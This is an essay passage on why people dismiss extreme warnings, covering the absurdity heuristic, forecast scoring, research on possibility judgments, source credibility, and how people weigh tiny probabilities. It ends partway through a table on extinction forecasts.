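Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is best known for warning that AI could kill everyone, describes absurdity in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* as the opposite of representativeness. People who rely on representativeness judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case, as Tversky and Kahneman's participants did when they guessed professions from personality sketches. With absurdity, the less something resembles the typical case, the less likely it seems. Yudkowsky's examples from 2007 are an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, the dead coming back to life and machines thinking, though the last already sounds much less strange than the others.

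Yudkowsky names three circumstances in which the heuristic becomes a bias. One is when people know the underlying laws but reject what those laws imply because it seems strange. Someone who can calculate how fast a helium balloon will rise should trust the calculation, however odd it seems for an object to fall upward. In 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest faced a fraud charge for selling shares in a company that hoped to send the human voice across the Atlantic. His accusers called his promises "absurd and deliberately misleading", but radio carried speech across the ocean soon afterwards.

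People can also reject statistics and other abstract evidence because the conclusion sounds absurd. Yudkowsky's example is the disputed claim that extra medical spending has, on average, no effect on health, which people reject because they think it obvious that medicine cures. NASA's doubts about its own low ozone readings are a clearer example.

Finally, people use the heuristic in areas where what counts as normal changes too much for it to work at all. Yudkowsky thinks this is true of most fifty-year forecasts.

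Laypeople can rarely do the calculation or assess the statistics themselves, so they have to trust somebody who has. They can more easily notice that a forecast concerns a new technology several decades from now. Today's sense of what is normal may be out of date by then, which is a reason to give less weight to how absurd the forecast sounds, but not a reason to believe it.

Yudkowsky thinks some things cannot happen. As far as he knows, none of the twentieth century's surprises broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists knew in 1850. One reader of the essay pointed out that nuclear reactions break the 1850 version of the law, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy. Even with that correction, a claim that contradicts a well-tested law deserves far more doubt than one that merely sounds like a film. The warnings about gene-splicing accidents,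 ozone depletion, nuclear winter and the year 2000 problem did not contradict any such law.

### The silliness heuristic

People also dismiss claims for reasons unrelated to how likely they are. When researchers at the University of Cambridge planned to study existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects, news outlets illustrated the story with red-eyed robots. One headline announced a "Terminator centre". Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the University of Oxford, responded on the university's blog Practical Ethics by describing a "silliness heuristic", in which people glance at the surface of a message and decide that it is too silly to consider. He distinguished four kinds of silliness:

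- epistemic, when a claim seems obviously wrong, offends common sense or lacks credible support;
- practical, when believing it would change nothing for the listener;
- social, when taking it seriously would make the listener look foolish or link them with people of low status;
- political, when discussing it would harm the community, offend against something sacred or win few allies.

The absurdity heuristic mainly covers the epistemic kind, the only kind that bears directly on whether a claim is true. Even then, Sandberg thinks people notice that the claim resembles other silly things and seldom estimate a probability or look for experts. He thinks they mention the lack of experts mainly to end the discussion.

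Social silliness may also distort the evidence that outsiders see. If specialists keep quiet about a danger because they fear ridicule, the public will find few credible people who believe in it and reasonably conclude that the case is weak. Professionals are probably affected too. A reader of Sandberg's post who had assessed risks for large infrastructure projects said that assessors quickly ignored risks outside normal experience.

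Sandberg blames the news media for part of the problem. Journalists like a striking contrast, such as one between an ancient university and a robot uprising, and they illustrate it with familiar images even when the researchers explain that the real danger is quite different. Other journalists then copy the story and form their impressions from it. This account of the headlines is plausible, but Sandberg offers no data on whether they changed what readers believed.

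Sandberg suggests that the effort spent on checking a claim should depend on how likely it seems, how much it would matter if true, and how much later effort the check could save. If astronomers disagreed about whether a large asteroid might hit the Earth, most people would gladly pay them to find out, but hardly anyone would fund research on the risk from summoning demons. Under this approach, a claim about human extinction would deserve some checking even at a low probability.

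### When to stop checking

Sandberg's rule needs a rough starting probability, and a listener who finds a claim absurd may think its probability is too low to bother with. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, faced this difficulty in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*. He had mocked Neom, a Saudi project that included a skyscraper about as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. A reader worried about the post because its main argument was that the building was absurd. Alexander believed in several things that other people find absurd, including the risk from AI.

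He replied that every argument relies at some point on judging something absurd. If he calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget, he would still be assuming that Saudi builders could not work ten times more cheaply than everyone else. If he researched Saudi building costs, he would be assuming that the country was not hiding an amazing construction technology. Nobody can check every assumption, so at some stage people have to trust their own sense of what is ridiculous.

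Alexander thinks a writer can fairly stop arguing where readers already agree, but not when people hold serious views on both sides. When he was young, a friend recommended a book of supposed scientific studies of extrasensory perception (ESP), and he searched for rebuttals. He found only people laughing at the idea, so he didn't learn what was wrong with the studies. By the same standard, calling a warning absurd is not an adequate reply when informed people disagree about it.

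Alexander offers what he calls parts of "a mediocre answer" for people thinking alone. They can write down predictions and see how often the things they called nearly impossible happen. They can reconsider when someone they trust brings them facts, and occasionally investigate a belief they feel sure about. They can also ask why a claim came to their attention. Someone who picks a number between one and a million for no reason can safely assume that a random draw will not produce it. But the Saudi government planned to spend $500 billion on Neom, so anyone who calls the project absurd has to explain why the government planned it. Alexander's explanation was that the king was a megalomaniac and people were afraid to disagree with him. He admits that this is an argument about motives, which he normally distrusts.

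That last question suits extreme warnings particularly well, because someone made the effort to issue them. Sometimes a desire for money or attention easily explains why, but Molina and Rowland were not selling anything.

### Is "absurd" worse than "I don't know"?

Yudkowsky claims that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic has done "worse than maximum entropy". A maximum-entropy forecast spreads probability evenly over the possible answers, so it gives 50% for a yes-or-no question. On this view, people who dismissed claims as absurd would have done better to say they did not know.

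One reader of the essay objected that Yudkowsky's examples were a highly selected sample. People remember the ridiculed ideas that came true, such as flying machines and radio across the ocean, and forget most of the others. *Denying the possible* (Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how people judge what can happen, mentions the alchemists who spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold and the inventors who tried to build perpetual motion machines. Another reader quoted Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown.

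A fair test would need a list of all the claims that sounded absurd at some past date, including the failures nobody remembers. The first reader recalled a list of predictions from 1900, about half of which had turned out roughly right. But this is only one list, recalled from memory, and it doesn't show how many of the correct predictions sounded absurd at the time.

Without such a list, one can still work out how often absurd-sounding claims would have to come true for Yudkowsky to be right. The logarithmic score, a standard way to grade forecasts, gives each one a penalty:

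penalty = −log₂(probability given to what actually happened)

Someone who always says 50% pays a penalty of 1 every time. Now suppose that "absurd" means a probability of 1%. A person who uses the word pays only 0.0145 when the claim turns out false, but 6.64 when it turns out true. If a share f of the claims come true, the average penalty is:

6.64 × f + 0.0145 × (1 − f)

This is more than 1 only when f is above about 0.149, so calling claims absurd is worse than saying "I don't know" only if more than about 15% of them come true. The table gives the total penalty for 100 claims (lower is better).

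| Claims that come true, out of 100 | Always saying "absurd" (1%) | Always saying 10% | Always saying 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 18 | 100 |
| 4 | 28 | 28 | 100 |
| 10 | 68 | 47 | 100 |
| 15 | 101 | 63 | 100 |

The forecaster who says 10% starts to do better than the one who says "absurd" (1%) much earlier, once about 4 claims in 100 come true. If 10 in 100 come true, so that 10% is exactly right, "absurd" does clearly worse. One of the readers explained that, in every ten such claims, the forecaster who says 1% gives the true one a tenth of the probability it should have. They also give each of the nine false ones a 99% chance of being false instead of 90%, but this improves their result by a factor of only about 2.4 over all nine.

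People who use "absurd" to mean a chance below 1% have less room for error. If they mean one in a million, they do worse than someone who says "I don't know" once about 5% of the claims come true.

Yudkowsky's claim is probably wrong as a general statement, because it is hard to believe that more than 15% of everything people have found absurd came true. The claim is more plausible for a narrower group, such as specialists' forecasts about technology several decades ahead, but he gives no count for either group.

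The comparison also depends on what "I don't know" means. If only one of a hundred rival forecasts can be right, spreading probability evenly gives each 1%, the same number used for "absurd" in the table.

Much of the dispute comes from using "absurd" in two senses. The word can describe how a claim sounds, or it can mean that the claim is very unlikely to be true. Sounding absurd may be a good reason to consider a claim somewhat less likely, but without further evidence it can't justify near-certainty that a distant forecast is false.

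The score also doesn't measure how much harm each mistake does. In the first row of the table, the person who calls all 100 claims absurd has by far the best result, even if the one true claim was a warning of catastrophe.

### How people decide what is possible

Psychologists have studied a related judgment, whether a strange event could ever happen, and found that young children are much stricter than adults. In a 2007 experiment by Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey, which Goulding and colleagues describe, most 4- to 6-year-olds said that events such as drinking onion juice or growing a beard down to one's toes could not happen in real life. They understood the question, because they accepted ordinary events such as eating an apple and rejected impossible ones such as walking through a brick wall. Eight-year-olds accepted more of the strange events, but still far fewer than adults did. Other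 researchers have replicated the finding many times, including with children in China and Iran.

Children make this mistake when an event is unlike anything they know. Low probability alone does not cause it. If children see a bag with ten blue marbles and one red one, they generally understand that someone could draw the red one. Thinking of a way an unfamiliar event could happen does not help them much. In another experiment, 6- and 7-year-olds suggested that a person might get a peacock from a pet shop, and then mostly denied that anyone could have a pet peacock.

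Even toddlers can tell the improbable from the impossible when they see an event for themselves. Stahl and Feigenson (2024), in *Young children distinguish the impossible from the merely improbable*, compared how well 335 two- and three-year-olds learned after watching nearly identical events. Children who had seen a seemingly impossible event were much better at learning the name of a new toy. Shtulman, who was not involved in the study, told a reporter that children are less able to make the distinction without physical evidence (WHQR, 2024). Adults usually hear extreme warnings without such evidence too, as descriptions of something nobody can yet see.

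Adults readily accept that a person could drink onion juice, but they disagree about whether stranger events are possible. Shtulman and Tong (2013), in *Cognitive parallels between moral judgment and modal judgment*, asked 146 American students whether 16 extraordinary events would ever be physically possible. The events included bringing back an extinct species, transplanting a brain and teleporting an object to a distant place. The students said yes to an average of 7.3 events, but individual totals ranged from 2 to 15.

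Students who judged more of the 16 events possible tended to think of conditions under which an event could happen, for example that a brain transplant might work if doctors developed the right life support, while those who judged fewer possible tended to cite general principles that ruled it out. Students who judged more events possible also considered more odd or offensive actions morally permissible, although the link was modest (a correlation of 0.34, where 1 is a perfect match). Rejecting a strange claim may therefore reflect a person's general habits of thought as well as the claim itself. The experiment cannot show which students were right, because nobody knows how many of the events will become possible.

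Many adults seem to judge whether something is possible by asking whether they have heard of anything similar. People usually accept that someone could live to 120 but not to 200, though few could name a biological reason for the difference. Goulding and Friedman (2021) tested this idea in *Possibility judgments may depend on assessments of similarity to known events*, using 80 events that ranged from ordinary to impossible. Of the 120 American adults in their final sample, 56 rated whether each event could ever happen, and 64 rated whether they had heard of it, or something like it, happening.

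The average ratings had a correlation of 0.92, but this was inflated by the extremes on the list, which ranged from baseball caps to eating lightning for dinner. For the 18 events that people found neither clearly impossible nor clearly familiar, the correlation was 0.61. The researchers caution that these are averages over many people, so they do not prove that any one person judges possibility by searching for a similar case. The evidence of cause and effect is better for children, who become more willing to believe in a pet zebra after hearing about a pet elephant.

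De Brigard, Henne and Stanley (2021), in *Perceived similarity of imagined possible worlds affects judgments of counterfactual plausibility*, asked 6,405 participants across seven studies about ways the world might have been different. How plausible people found an imagined world depended partly on how similar it seemed to the real one.

If people judge a warning by whether they can remember something similar, they will tend to doubt a warning of human extinction whatever the evidence for it. Nobody can remember a technology that killed everyone, and that would be true even if the warning were right. The lack of an exact precedent is therefore almost no evidence against the warning (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), though it may be what makes the warning feel absurd.

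Haste does not seem to be the main reason people reject claims that sound absurd. Adults forced to answer quickly become more likely to call immoral acts impossible, but no more likely to call improbable events impossible. In *The Development of Modal Intuitions* (2024), an experiment with 123 children and 40 adults, both groups took longer to judge improbable events than ordinary or impossible ones.

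Whether people call an event impossible also depends on the answers they are offered. In *Not yesterday, but maybe tomorrow* (2026), Khan and Starmans studied 240 children and 550 adults. At every age, people called fewer events impossible when they could answer "possible, but unlikely" than when the only alternative was "possible". Some people who dismiss a warning in a yes-or-no poll may therefore only think the event is unlikely, which is a reasonable view of most extreme warnings.

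### "Killer robots" and science fiction

Science fiction might make a danger look silly, as Sandberg fears, or give people a frightening example to compare it with. Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using films to scare the public.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this in *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?* and summarized the experiment on the website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half the participants answered the film questions first, so they had science fiction in mind when they gave their views on the weapons. The researchers also tested whether calling the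 weapons "killer robots" made a difference.

Neither the label nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. In earlier research, Carpenter similarly found that support for the campaign did not depend on whether the question used its name, the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". But the term did seem to affect press coverage.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the most devoted viewers opposed them more strongly when the film questions came first. The link with viewing habits might only mean that people who dislike such weapons also like such films. The effect of question order is better evidence because the researchers controlled the order, but it appeared only in a small part of the sample. For those viewers at least, a reminder of science fiction made the danger seem more serious, which is the opposite of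 what Sandberg's account would predict.

Films can also make a technology seem less strange. In an experiment by the psychologist Markus Appel and his co-authors, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer understanding of such robots afterward than people who watched a different film.

These experiments don't directly test how people treat extreme warnings. Young and Carpenter measured opposition to a type of weapon, not belief in a catastrophe, and the studies of possibility were about things like peacocks and brain transplants. None of them varied how absurd a warning sounded while keeping the evidence the same. Researchers could do that by describing one danger to two randomly chosen groups, citing the same experts and the same probability. One group would read about a robot uprising, and the other would read something as dull as a title Sandberg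 once suggested, "Reducing the risk of intelligence excursions". Any difference in belief would come from the wording. To learn whether dismissing the warning was a mistake, researchers would also have to collect ratings of how absurd many current forecasts sound, then wait to see which come true.

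## Judging the messenger instead of the argument

People also judge a warning by the speaker's expertise and trustworthiness, and a speaker can have one without the other. An honest neighbour may worry about a product without knowing anything about it, and the company's chief engineer may know how dangerous it is but have strong reasons to hide the danger.

### Why relying on a messenger can be rational

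Someone who cannot check a claim can still learn from someone who can, as patients do when they take a doctor's advice. How much they learn depends on both the expertise and the trustworthiness of the source. Suppose an honest expert recognizes a danger 90% of the time when it is real and sees one 10% of the time when there is none. A warning from this expert has a likelihood ratio of 9, so a listener who had put the probability of danger at 10% should raise it to 50%.

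Suppose there is a 50% chance that a sponsor has paid the expert to announce a danger regardless of the evidence. The expert would then give the warning in 95% of cases where the danger is real and 55% of cases where it is not. The ratio falls to about 1.7, so the same listener should raise their estimate of the danger only from 10% to 16%. An honest person who is guessing has a ratio of 1, so the listener learns nothing from their warning. These illustrative numbers show why great expertise cannot make up for doubtful honesty, nor honesty for a lack of expertise.

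### The same article under different names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students a booklet of four articles on current controversies. Each article ended with the name of its supposed source, and the researchers varied the name but not the text. Five days before receiving the booklet, the students had rated the trustworthiness of a long list of people and publications in what seemed to be an unrelated opinion survey.

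One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a practical nuclear-powered submarine. Some students saw it attributed to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and others saw it attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. About 94% of the students considered Oppenheimer trustworthy, and about 1% said the same of *Pravda*.

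The main results come from the 61 students who attended all three sessions. To measure persuasion, the researchers counted how often students moved towards an article's position and subtracted how often they moved away from it. The net figure was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. For the submarine article, it was 36% under Oppenheimer's name and zero under *Pravda*'s. On one topic, the future of cinemas, the article persuaded slightly more students under a film gossip columnist's name than under *Fortune* magazine's.

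The students learned the content of articles from sources they distrusted but were less willing to accept it. They answered 81.5% of factual questions correctly after reading those articles, about the same as after reading the others (84.0%).

Four weeks later the difference in persuasion had disappeared. The net figure had dropped to about 12% for trusted sources and risen to about 14% for distrusted ones. Psychologists call this delayed gain a sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought that students still remembered the claims but no longer connected them with their sources. This did not make the students fairer judges of the articles, because a reader who no longer connects a claim with *Pravda* has lost a good reason to doubt it.

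Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect when people closely associate a speaker with a position. Many Americans probably could not think of nuclear winter without thinking of Carl Sagan, so their opinion of him may have continued to affect their view of the theory.

### How much the source matters

Later experiments give a better estimate of the size of the effect. *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 53 sets of results from 4,502 participants. Credible sources were more persuasive than non-credible ones by an average of 0.42 standard deviations (a unit based on how much individual answers vary) immediately after the message, and by 0.23 at a second test, typically about two weeks later.

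A gap of 0.42 is modest. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person who heard the credible source would be more persuaded about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the source made no difference. The effect was much larger for people who had no opinion on the subject and knew little about it.

| Participants | Gap immediately | Gap later |
|---|---|---|
| No existing opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
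| No existing opinion, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Existing opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Existing opinion, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The first row describes most people who hear a warning about a new technology. The messenger therefore probably matters most when a warning is new, and less once people have made up their minds.

The analysis also supports Hovland and Weiss's explanation of the sleeper effect. In a 1953 experiment it includes, researchers reminded some participants who had given the message three weeks after they received it. The gap was 0.75 among those participants and 0.02 among the rest.

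These averages may overstate the effect in ordinary life. Researchers often compared sources as different as Oppenheimer and *Pravda*, and Kumkale and colleagues left out experiments in which participants did not notice a difference in credibility. Attributing a message to one respectable scientist rather than another would presumably matter less.

People also rely less on the speaker when they care about the subject. In an experiment by Chaiken (1980), a likeable or unlikeable speaker gave readers either six arguments or two. Readers with a personal stake in the subject found six arguments more persuasive than two, and the speaker's likeability made no difference to them. But counting arguments is also a shortcut, because six claims that a layperson cannot check are not much better than two.

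People can judge an obviously weak argument more harshly when it comes from a speaker with a high reputation. Times Higher Education's *Findings* describes an experiment in which readers reacted far more negatively to weak arguments from a professor than to the same kind of arguments from a school student. The researchers thought readers had expected more of the professor.

### Arguing against one's own interest

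Walster, Aronson and Abrahams showed in 1966 that even a disreputable speaker can be convincing. In their experiment, a convicted criminal argued that the courts should have either more power or less. He persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, which would have suited him. But he was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, which self-interest couldn't explain. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* uses this result to illustrate how people come to trust a speaker.

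Later research suggests that speakers who testify against their own side become more persuasive only by removing suspicion of bias. They were more persuasive than biased speakers, but not significantly more persuasive than neutral ones.

The participants' reasoning was sound. Suppose that a manufacturer would call its product safe 99% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it were dangerous. The company's assurance then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 in favour of safety. But the company would call the product dangerous 10% of the time if it were dangerous and 1% of the time if it were safe, so an admission of danger has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of danger. By this reasoning, DuPont's ridicule of the ozone theory in 1975 was very weak evidence, while its decision in 1988 to stop making CFCs was much stronger.

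To judge a warning by the speaker's interest, listeners have to identify that interest correctly, which is sometimes difficult. When leaders of AI companies warn about AI, for example, some people hear an admission that could hurt the company, and others hear an advertisement for how powerful its product is.

### Who counts as an expert

Judging speakers by their credentials works only if people recognize the same credentials. *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, 2010) tries to explain why the public persistently disagrees about facts on which expert scientists largely agree. It proposes that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit their group's values, a tendency called cultural cognition.

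In one experiment, Americans read about fictional scientists with degrees and posts at leading universities. Each had supposedly written a book about climate change, nuclear waste or laws on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers randomly varied whether the book described the risk as high or low, then asked participants whether the author was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

The scientist's qualifications were the same in both versions of the book, but the answers depended heavily on whether the conclusion suited the reader's values. People who favoured equality and collective action were much more likely to accept the climate scientist as an expert if the book said climate change was dangerous, while people who favoured individual freedom and traditional authority were much more likely to do so if it said the danger was uncertain.

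This undermines one of Goldman's suggestions, which was to count how many experts agree. If people count only the experts whose conclusions they like, each side will sincerely believe that most experts support it.

Some of this behaviour is reasonable. Anyone who already has good evidence for a fact should think less of a professor who denies it, just as most people would doubt a geographer who called the Earth flat. The mistake is to dismiss experts because they contradict a belief, and then treat the lack of good experts on the other side as further support for that belief. But in this experiment, people's opinions of the scientist followed their values, which are not evidence about the climate.

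Researchers disagree about how much cultural cognition limits communication. If people accept only experts they find congenial, telling them that scientists agree should drive the two sides further apart. In *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, van der Linden (2017) responded to criticism from Kahan by arguing that this prediction has largely failed. He was not a neutral judge, since he was defending his own team's research. Still, people can favor congenial experts without being polarized by news of a consensus, because it is easier to reject one unfamiliar scientist than a report that nearly all scientists agree.

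*Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* takes a similar middle position, arguing that citizens can reliably judge which scientists to trust, using climate change as its example. It blames many Americans' failure to do so on irresponsible news media, social circles divided by political party, and cultural cognition. If that is right, laypeople may judge messengers best before a warning becomes a political issue.

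### Speakers who do not follow their own advice

Climate researchers often report that people question their sincerity because they fly to conferences or live in large houses. *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2016) tested how much this matters in two large online surveys. Participants read about a researcher who advised people to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport. The descriptions differed in the size of the researcher's own carbon footprint.

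Participants found researchers with small carbon footprints more credible and said they were more likely to follow their advice. Attari concluded that advocates "need to be the change they wish to see", according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible when they practice what they preach* (2016). The same team later found that researchers' footprints also affected support for the public policies they recommended. Researchers who had reduced a large footprint lost much less credibility than those who had not reduced theirs.

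*No One's Perfect*, published in Behavioral Scientist, reports that participants cared more about a scientist's home energy use than about the scientist's flying, although flying contributed far more to the scientist's emissions. Home energy use may be easier for people to compare with their own.

A speaker's conduct is some evidence of whether the speaker believes a warning and whether the advice is practical, but it is very weak evidence about the climate. One person's flights make almost no difference to global temperatures, so a scientist might be convinced of the danger and still fly abroad to work with colleagues. A listener who rejects climate science because a scientist flies is treating a doubt about the person as evidence about the atmosphere. The surveys mainly measured whether people would save energy, so they do not show how many listeners reject the science for this reason.

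### Scientists and journalists on AI's energy use

A recent experiment about AI found that the messenger made hardly any difference. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) surveyed 2,142 Americans and registered their main predictions in advance. Some participants read that AI could greatly reduce the energy buildings use, while others read that it might consume as much electricity as a whole country. The text cited either a scientific source or a news article, and a control group read nothing.

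Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5. The table shows how far each text moved the ratings from that average.

| Text | Scientific source | News article |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the text mattered a great deal and its source barely at all, even though participants trusted scientists much more than the news media. Before reading anything, the control group gave scientists an average trust score of 74 out of 100 and the news media 47. The researchers found a significant difference between the messengers on only one outcome, people's interest in buying a fridge with AI. With 14 outcomes and two kinds of text, one such result could easily arise by chance.

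This does not overturn the earlier experiments, because the two messengers were much more alike than Oppenheimer and *Pravda*. The texts differed by only a few words, such as "a recent scientific study" in one and "a recent news article" in the other. Both gave the same precise figures, so readers of the news version could reasonably assume scientists had produced them. Many Americans also had opinions about AI by 2025, and existing opinions tend to weaken the effect of a source. The researchers had planned to test whether the results depended on how much each participant trusted scientists and the news media, but left that for later work.

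Brodeur and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment on home heating in which the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness did not affect people's choices, while the wording of the message did. Changing the messenger may therefore achieve little for everyday claims from ordinary, respectable sources. Neither experiment tested a warning of catastrophe, which people might examine more suspiciously.

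### When each cue is informative

Agreement among experts is most informative when they reached their conclusions independently. If one expert's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 3, a second independent opinion of the same quality raises the combined ratio to 9, but a second expert who repeats the first leaves it at 3. Outsiders can find it hard to see how experts' conclusions are connected. The studies that predict famine after a nuclear war, for example, share the assumption that soot reaches the stratosphere.

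A track record is useful if it concerns similar questions and includes the speaker's false alarms, because someone who predicts a disaster every year will eventually be right. A Nobel Prize shows that a scientist has done excellent research, not that they forecast well. Few people have issued enough extreme warnings to be scored on them, so listeners usually have to rely on the speaker's record with smaller, more frequent predictions.

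People who give something up to issue a warning are more likely to be sincere. The biologists who signed the Berg letter, for example, delayed their own work, so they were probably sincere. But sincere people can be mistaken, as some of the signers seem to have been about the risk of a cancer epidemic, so a speaker's sacrifice is weak evidence that the warning is correct.

Agreement among people with opposed interests is harder to dismiss, because no single motive could have produced it. When both a manufacturer and its critics say that a product is dangerous, a listener does not have to decide which of them is more honest. Such agreement may also reduce the problem that Kahan and colleagues found, since people on each side can hear the conclusion from someone they already accept as an expert. But it often comes late. DuPont took nearly fourteen years to act on the ozone warning, so a listener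 in 1975 who held out for the company and the chemists to agree would have waited until after the ozone hole appeared.

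## How people treat tiny chances of enormous harm

Even listeners who trust the speaker and do not find the warning absurd have to decide how much weight to give its probability. Some people react to a one-in-a-thousand chance as if it were much larger, and others treat it as zero.

### Giving small chances too much weight

The standard way to value a gamble is to multiply each outcome by its probability. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, proposed that people instead multiply each outcome by a "decision weight". The weight is generally lower than the probability, except when the probability is low. This exception may help explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

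Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured these weights by having 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts of money. The median student thought a 1% chance of losing $400 was as bad as losing $14 for certain, although the average loss from that gamble is only $4. The researchers summarized the choices about losses with this formula, where p is the probability and w(p) is its weight:

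w(p) = p^0.69 ÷ (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

For a 5% chance of a loss, the weight is about 11%, meaning that the chance influenced the students' choices as if it were about twice as likely. This doesn't mean they believed the chance was 11%, since the computer had told them it was 5%.

The students were not playing for real money, but the effect seems to persist when people are. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in Beijing in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income. Even at the highest stakes, these students valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its average payoff.

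The formula fits well only between 5% and 95%. At one in a million, it would give a weight about 72 times the probability itself. People who weighted small risks that heavily would rarely leave home, so people must treat very low probabilities in some other way.

### Paying nothing or far too much

McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss whose chance varied from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the average loss except at 1%, where the bids split into two clusters. Some people bid nothing, and others bid much more than the average loss of four cents.

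The researchers then raised the loss to $40 and kept the chance at 1%. The bids split in a similar way, and the split lasted through 50 rounds. The bidders could not learn much from practice, because a loss with a 1% chance in each round has about a 60% chance of never happening in 50 rounds.

An average can hide a split like this. If half a group would pay nothing to avoid a 1% chance of losing $40 and the other half would pay 80 cents, the average is 40 cents. That equals the expected loss, so the group looks sensible, although nobody in it values avoiding the risk at 40 cents.

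*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an insurance experiment with larger sums and very small probabilities. Again, many people would pay nothing, while many others offered surprisingly large amounts. When the probability was vague, fewer people refused to pay and the rest offered more. This second result may be more relevant to extreme warnings, which seldom come with an exact probability. It suggests that a scientist who replaces "we don't know how likely this is" with a precise small number may lead some listeners to stop worrying.

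Researchers have suggested several reasons why people ignore small chances. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones, perhaps because they refuse to protect themselves against risks below some threshold of probability. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, argue that finding out the true probability of a rare event takes effort, which can stop people from buying insurance even at a good price. On this account, ignoring a remote danger is partly a sensible way to save time. *High Stakes Decision Making* offers another explanation, that people assume a disaster will not happen to them. One of its examples is the chemical industry before 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

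### Fear and familiarity

The kind of harm also affects how much people care about its probability. In 2001 the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people to imagine an experiment that might give them a painful but harmless electric shock. The median person would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was a loss of $20, the median person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance.

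The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls people's insensitivity to the likelihood of a dreadful outcome probability neglect. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser argue that people may pay nearly as much to remove a dreadful risk as to remove one twenty times as likely. They asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some students read that the risk was 1 in 100,000 and others that it was 1 in 1,000,000. Students who read about the larger risk should have offered about ten times as much, but the difference was far smaller.

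People may round a tiny chance of human extinction down to zero, even though one might expect them to fear such a dreadful outcome however unlikely it is. Extinction is abstract, and most people can imagine an electric shock more easily than the death of everyone, so the danger may provoke no feeling.

People also treat a rare event differently when they learn about it from experience rather than from a description. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues let some participants read the probabilities in a pair of gambles, while others learned them by drawing sample outcomes. Those who read the probabilities chose as if they gave rare outcomes too much weight, and those who drew samples chose as if they gave them too little. One reason is that small samples often miss rare events. Someone who draws ten times from a gamble with a 5% chance of a loss has about a 60% chance of never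 seeing the loss.

People know most technologies from experience, but they learn of a scientist's warning through a description. In 1974, a person might have used spray cans for years without noticing any harm and read one newspaper article about the ozone layer. This may partly explain why experts and users can disagree about a danger even when they have heard the same figures.

### Making small numbers mean something

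Few people have a feel for the difference between one in 100,000 and one in a million. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) tested whether people could judge which chemical plants were safer from information about the chance of a serious accident. People could do so only with fairly rich context. In particular, they needed comparisons with other risks at different points on the probability scale, so that they could draw on their own sense of how dangerous those risks were.

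The format used to state a small chance matters too. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that counts, such as 5 in every 10,000 people, may be more useful than percentages for chances below 1%. It advises against comparing "1 in X" figures, because some readers think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500. It also suggests giving the same number in more than one format.

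This advice works best for dangers that strike some people and not others. If five out of 10,000 patients react badly to a drug, doctors can count them. The risk of human extinction can't be counted this way because there is only one human species.

### An answer that changed 750,000-fold

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with a record of accurate short-term predictions, put it at 1%.

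The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median of 5%. It then showed people from the same sample ten examples of other probabilities and asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance.

| Median answer | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after examples |
|---|---|---|
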